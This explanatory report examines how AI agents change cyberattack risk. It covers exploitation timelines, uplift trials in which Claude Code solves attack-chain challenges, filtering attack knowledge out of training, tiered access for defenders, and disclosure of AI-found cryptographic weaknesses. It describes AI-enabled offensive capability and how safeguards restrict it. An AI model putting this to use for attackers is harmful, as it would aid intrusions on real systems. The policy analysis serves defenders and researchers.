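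The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. If such counts vary randomly from year to year, the increase is about five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Better detection could explain part of it. The total is small compared with the nearly 42,000 vulnerability entries to which NIST added details in 2025, although many of those are less severe or older.

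### How long systems stay exposed

The age of a vulnerability record matters because attackers and defenders often race to act on it. Google measures the time to exploit, which is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. The figure is negative if the attack comes first. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025.

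A system's exposure also depends on how quickly its owner installs the patch. Count both dates from the patch's release, and let *E* be the day of the first attack anywhere and *P* the day the owner installs the patch. The exposed period in days is

$$\max(0,\;P-E)$$

The table combines the published averages for *E* with two invented installation times.

| Year | Average first attack | Exposed days if installed after 7 days | Exposed days if installed after 30 days |
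|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 day before | 8 | 31 |
| 2025 | 7 days before | 14 | 37 |

An owner who took 30 days to install a patch would have finished before exploitation began in 2018, but 37 days after it began in 2025. Installing patches within a week cuts the exposed period to 14 days. Even immediate installation leaves seven days, because the owner can't install a patch before it exists. During those seven days, the owner has to rely on general hardening and on noticing the intrusion.

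The averages include only flaws that somebody exploited, so they do not describe a typical vulnerability. They can also combine very different cases. If attackers exploit one flaw 70 days before its patch and another 56 days after, the average is −7 days. An owner who installs each patch after 30 days is exposed to the first flaw for 100 days and to the second for none, an average of 50 days rather than the 37 in the table. Because the average mixes such cases, it can fall when zero-days make up more of the exploited flaws, even if attackers who start from public records are no faster.

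Retrieval cannot explain most of the fall. The average had already dropped by 64 of the 70 days by 2024, before the attacks by agents described above. A negative figure also means that the first attackers often acted before the patch, and usually before an agent could have retrieved a detailed public record. Public documents can still help later attackers. For example, Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, as a zero-day, and three more followed after Microsoft released patches in late July.

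### Published exploits and later attacks

The later groups in the SharePoint case may have learned about the flaw from the patch or public reports, bought an exploit, or found the flaw themselves. The order of events doesn't show which. Larger comparisons of vulnerabilities with and without published exploit code have the same problem.

Popularity alone can create a strong correlation. Suppose attackers exploit 30% of flaws in popular products and 1% of flaws in obscure ones, whether or not anyone has published an exploit. Researchers publish exploits more often for popular products, because more people care about them. In this invented example, there are 1,100 flaws:

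| Products | Attacked, exploit published | Attacked, no exploit published |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Obscure | 1 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| All | 25 of 180 (13.9%) | 15 of 920 (1.6%) |

Flaws with a published exploit are more than eight times as likely to be attacked as those without one, even though publication has no effect. A researcher could correct for popularity by analysing each row separately, but severity and ease of exploitation cause the same problem and are harder to measure.

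Attacks can also be the cause of publication, since researchers may analyse and publish an exploit because it is already being used. Publication can make existing attacks easier to detect, because security companies use the code to write detection rules. Recorded attacks would then rise after publication even if the real number had not changed.

Attackers reuse published tools. Several operations in the cases from Anthropic ran on public agent frameworks or on versions derived from them. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that Google's analysts think the public release and apparent success of malware from TeamPCP, a criminal group, will probably encourage imitators. But reuse does not show how many more attacks happen because tools are published, since some of these attackers would have used other tools.

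A stronger study would compare similar flaws whose exploits became public at different times for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as the date of a conference. It would count attempted attacks each day before and after publication, with the same detection method throughout. It would also have to separate the effect of the exploit from that of the patch, since the two often come out at nearly the same time, as with React2Shell.

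Results from before 2025 might not apply now. When few people could work out an exploit from a patch, publishing exploit code may have given many attackers something they could not make themselves. CyberBinGym showed that agents can now often work out a flaw from its patch, though they less often produce a working exploit. As agents improve, withholding exploit code is likely to delay attackers less than it once did.

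## Dual-use risk and the choice of who gets which knowledge

Withholding a write-up of a flaw achieves little if attackers' agents can work out the flaw from its patch. Any decision to restrict a document, a model or a discovery therefore depends on what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term marginal risk for the risk that AI models with downloadable weights add to that from closed models, web search and other existing technology. For an agent with retrieval, the marginal risk is the harm people can do with the agent and its knowledge base beyond what they could already do with public material and ordinary tools.

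### Measuring what an agent adds

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success causes harm *h* on average. With the subscript 1 for attackers who have the agent and 0 for the same attackers without it, the marginal risk is

$$N_1p_1h_1-N_0p_0h_0$$

In an invented example, a criminal who attacks ten companies a month by hand and gets into 10% of them has one victim a month. With an agent that gets into only 5% but attacks 200 a month, the criminal has ten. Tests on a fixed set of challenges measure the success rate but not the increase in the number of attacks, although Zhuo and colleagues argue that cost and scale matter more to an attacker than flawless performance.

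The answer also depends on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attack scenarios, such as ransomware against small businesses. It estimates the risk in each scenario if AI gave attackers no significant help, then if every attacker used AI fully. This comparison measures the effect of AI as a whole. A researcher deciding whether to release one more attacking agent would compare it with the agents criminals already have, and would find a much smaller effect.

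Kapoor and colleagues recommend that analysts describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before estimating the risk a model adds. Analysts should then, they say, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their own assumptions. In 2024 they applied this method to automated searches for vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully in this way.

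That judgement is nearly three years old, and attackers such as GTG-10007 have since had agents search for unknown flaws. It also rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and much of the current debate is about how to ensure that they do. A low marginal risk also does not settle whether to release something, because the framework does not weigh the risk against the benefits.

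### People with chatbots, and an agent on its own

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial for AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave half of its 157 participants access to AI models and the rest none. Everyone attempted security challenges that included three attack chains, each a series of tasks making up a complete attack.

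On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for participants with a technical background. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. If half the participants were novices, there would have been about 39 in each group. With completion rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 11 points, so a gain of 18 points would be only 1.6 standard errors. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help novices, but better evidence that the models of 2025, used as chatbots, could not enable them to complete a difficult attack.

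Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped them get started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and AI may have changed who finished.

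Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured what people could do with the models as companies offered them, which is less than they could do without refusals.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same challenges with Claude Code (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in fees.

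| | Trial with people | Retest with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 157 people, half of them with AI models as chatbots | Claude Code, with a person dealing with stuck processes |
| Models | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
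| Result | Nearly everyone failed the harder chains | Claude Code solved every challenge |

The retest used newer models, which worked in a loop instead of advising a person. In the trial, participants had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out and describe the result well enough to get more advice. The instructions in the retest contained no meaningful security knowledge.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people were the limiting factor. Novices in these contests wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks, while experts included more technical detail and got better results. Under time pressure, many teams stopped collaborating with the assistant and handed it whole tasks.

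The newer models probably mattered too, since the choice of model made a large difference in the tests by Peng and colleagues. To separate the two changes, researchers would need to run the 2025 models as agents or give novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

Because the retest had no comparison group, it measured the agent's ability, not uplift. But nearly all the novices had failed the harder chains, and the agent completed them with almost no help, so it is a small step to infer that it would give novices uplift. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

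CTF challenges are weak evidence for that last step because each has a solution and nobody is watching the target. A real owner may notice the intruder, cut the connection or restore the system, and a real attacker has to choose a target and avoid arrest. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. They also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defence. If the same agents help owners close flaws sooner, the attack score overstates the marginal risk.

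In the retest, one AI model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. If the totals include that run, they slightly overstate the agent's speed from a clean start. Similarly, a victim who only partly cleans up after one intrusion could make the next one cheaper.

Neither study isolated the effect of retrieval, so the knowledge-base ablations are still the best evidence of how much an agent's success depends on the documents it retrieves.

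### Removing attack knowledge from training

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot later withdraw them, monitor their use or make every copy refuse a request. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that stay with the weights wherever someone runs them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

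Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score was still 48 points higher than Kimi K3's, compared with 57.5 points higher when the material was included. The removal therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement.

Something else must have produced the rest. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which involved much more practice across hundreds of kinds of task. Better programming and more persistent use of tools would help with an attack even if none of the practice tasks were attacks. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' objection that filtering cannot remove a model's general ability to reason about systems and write code.

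If Moonshot removed material only from the later training, the base model would have kept whatever it had learned about attacks in earlier training. Maier noted at the launch that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out.

A further problem is that retrieval may let an agent look up what its model never learned. The clearest evidence comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models knew much less about these threats but kept their other abilities, and further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. They could still use the information when it appeared in their input, as it would after a search.

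The early test by Fang and colleagues gives similar evidence for security. Descriptions of the flaws let GPT-4 exploit ones newer than its training data, but did not help the weaker models. A document can therefore supply a missing fact to a model that already has the skill to use it, but in this test it did not make up for a lack of skill.

Removing a dangerous skill from a model is probably harder in cybersecurity than in biology. Writing an exploit is much like ordinary debugging, which a developer wants the model to learn. An agent can also try an exploit on a copy of the software and see immediately whether it works, so it can learn by experiment what its documents omit. Someone following a biological procedure needs a laboratory and may wait days for a result.

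Filtering affects defenders too. A company that runs an open model on its own machines to keep its logs private gets the same weakened model as a criminal. The loss matters little for sorting alerts but more for penetration testing, where the tester has to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same knowledge base could show whether retrieval closes the 9.5-point gap between them, and so how much protection filtering still provides.

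### Giving defenders stronger models first

Companies that keep their models' weights private can choose who can use their models. OpenAI's trusted-access programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both give vetted defenders stronger cyber models first, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In an open letter of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They expected attacks to become more numerous and more complicated in the following months.

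*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the fullest case for differential access. It argues that developers usually decide on access by asking how criminals might misuse a capability, without asking which defenders could safely use it. It recommends promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. If no defenders had access, an attacker who stole or built a similar model would face defenders with no experience of it, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

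For managed access, it sketches three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of major operating systems, suppliers of security products | Almost anything, with minimal safeguards |
| 2 | Smaller security companies, independent researchers | Write proofs of concept, but not detailed plans for attacking a particular target |
| 3 | Everyone else | Ordinary work, with safeguards against dual-use requests |

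The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose a software maker finds a flaw with the new model on the first day and releases a fix after *m* days, and half of the remaining users install the fix every *k* days. If attackers get a similar model after *H* days, the share of users still exposed at that point is

$$2^{-(H-m)/k}\quad\text{for } H\ge m$$

Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to release a fix, and the share of users without it then halves every 30 days. If defenders have a 60-day head start, every user is still exposed when it ends. A 90-day head start leaves half of them exposed, and a 180-day head start leaves about 6%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out attackers who learn about the flaw from the fix itself. A short head start may therefore give almost no protection to equipment that owners rarely update.

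Good evidence shows that a provider's controls can restrain people who use its service. For example, OpenAI's default filters completely stopped GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym tests. There is much less evidence that early access makes the world's systems safer. In the summer of 2026, patches surged and attacks apparently did not, as we would expect if early access had given defenders a successful head start, but that difference has several other possible explanations.

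Zhuo and colleagues object that access controls stop working once similar models are widely available, because models leak and other developers build their own. The RAND retest partly supports them. Claude Code ran on models that anyone could use, so restricting Mythos Preview did not prevent those attacks. Differential access can withhold only the capabilities that the restricted model has beyond the best model available to attackers. Those capabilities may still matter for hard tasks, such as turning a memory flaw into a working exploit.

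*Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that the selected defenders become targets, as AI companies already have for attackers such as GTG-50020. Each additional organisation with access gives attackers another possible way in, which is a reason to keep the group small.

Keeping the higher access tiers small tends to exclude water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are frequent targets but seldom have the staff to qualify. To address this, *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. This works well for flaws that a supplier can patch, but it would have done little for the owners of the hacked FortiGate devices, because only they could change their weak passwords.

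Another of its proposals is for the developer or a government to keep control of a very capable системa and use it to run penetration tests for other organisations. A utility, for example, would receive a list of its own weaknesses without gaining access to a model it could use to attack others. The developer or government would have to choose whom to test first, and the utility would still need somebody to make the repairs.

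Differential access can apply to documents as well as models. Software makers often receive vulnerability reports before the public does, so that they can prepare a fix. Nobody can take back a leaked report the way a provider can close a misused account, so sharing a report early is safest when the fix is nearly ready.

### Publishing agents, benchmarks and knowledge bases

Researchers who build attacking agents have to decide what to publish. BountyBench explains its public release in an ethics statement. Such agents serve penetration testers as well as criminals, and the paper considers the added risk minimal because similar work was already public. It also argues that regulators need evidence and that other researchers must be able to reproduce results.

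The field's own mistakes strongly support the argument about reproducing results. For example, CVE-Bench's original grading was faulty, and Milner and colleagues found no real exploit in some solved challenges. Outsiders are much more likely to catch such errors when they can inspect the tasks and the records.

Giving regulators evidence is also a good reason to publish results, but it doesn't by itself require publishing the agent. A minister would learn much the same thing from RAND's retest whether or not RAND released its instructions to Claude Code.

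The claim of minimal added risk is true of many individual releases but misleading about their combined effect. If 20 releases each raised attackers' success rate by a hypothetical 2% of its previous level, the total increase would be 49%. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged.

Researchers can fairly reply that, by the same calculation, one group that withholds its agent forgoes the benefits and reduces the total by only 2%. Withholding would make a noticeable difference only if most groups did it, including those in other countries and outside universities.

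Defenders need much of the same material as attackers to test their systems and check their patches. If the owner of an exploit archive closes it, criminals may still have private copies, while honest newcomers would have no access. Withholding exploit details doesn't guarantee that defenders will have accurate information either, as the early false proofs of concept for React2Shell showed.

Still, defenders can usually install a patch without seeing an exploit, so they need the exploit less urgently than the patch. The case for delaying an exploit's release is strongest when a fix exists, few people have installed it and the exploit is difficult to write.

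In the ablations, the clearest gains came from exploit templates that closely matched the targets, which gives some idea of which documents deserve caution. Restricting large general collections would therefore hinder students and testers a lot but perhaps attackers only a little. It makes more sense to withhold ready-made templates for flaws that many owners have not yet patched.

Researchers could publish an agent's design and scores immediately and release such templates later, but other groups would then have to wait to repeat the exact experiment.

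### Weaknesses in encryption

The choice is harder when AI finds a weakness that nobody can patch quickly. Cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them, protects banking, software updates and most web traffic. As recently as April 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* left attacks on cryptography out of its analysis because they were beyond AI's capabilities.

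By July 2026, researchers at Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to improve two attacks on cryptographic algorithms and had published both. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use at the time.

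The companies handled their next findings differently, restricting access to them and withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the NIST-approved post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

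Any agent that searches for a published attack can find it. If the methods stay secret, an attacker has to rediscover the weakness, but rivals still learn from the announcement that there is one to find, as they do when a software flaw is patched. The companies could hardly avoid this, because users have to change their systems and need a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

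The dispute is about whether the research itself should slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work after they told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement mentions close consultation with the government about what to disclose, but no pause. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing such accounts. Accounts therefore still conflict over what the government asked for and how firmly.

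There is a serious argument for a pause. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials fear that China could steal their work. If the companies paused before developing a working method, there would be none to steal. The damage would also be harder to limit than with a software flaw, because an adversary may have recorded encrypted messages years ago, and moving to a new standard protects only future messages.

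The best-known objection comes from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports working with security agencies and delaying disclosure while people assess a discovery and prepare for it, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried and failed for years to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on them.

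Both sides accept some secrecy about methods. They disagree mainly about whether a rival is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of finding a weakness alone, and users would take six years to replace the old methods if nobody warned them. The chance that the rival gets there first is

$$1-0.95^6\approx 26\%$$

Now suppose that the companies do the research, their warning cuts the replacement time to two years, and the rival has a chance *t* each year of stealing the result. The risk becomes

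$$1-\bigl(0.95\,(1-t)\bigr)^2$$

This is 19% if *t* is 5% and 35% if *t* is 15%. With these invented figures, the research reduces the risk if the chance of theft is below about 10% a year. People who trust the companies' security will tend to agree with Goldwasser, but those who have read about recent intrusions at AI companies may not.

The calculation covers the decision to start the research. The companies have now given their warning, so most of that benefit has been achieved, and further work on the same weaknesses would mainly produce more detail for a thief to take. A pause on those weaknesses is therefore easier to defend now than it would have been a year ago.

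It is a poor argument for pausing all research on cryptography, however, because users will soon depend on new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was designed for the same purpose, and an AI model helped to show that it was weaker than its designers had thought. If the new standards have a similar fault, it will cost less if it is found before banks and governments finish moving to them.
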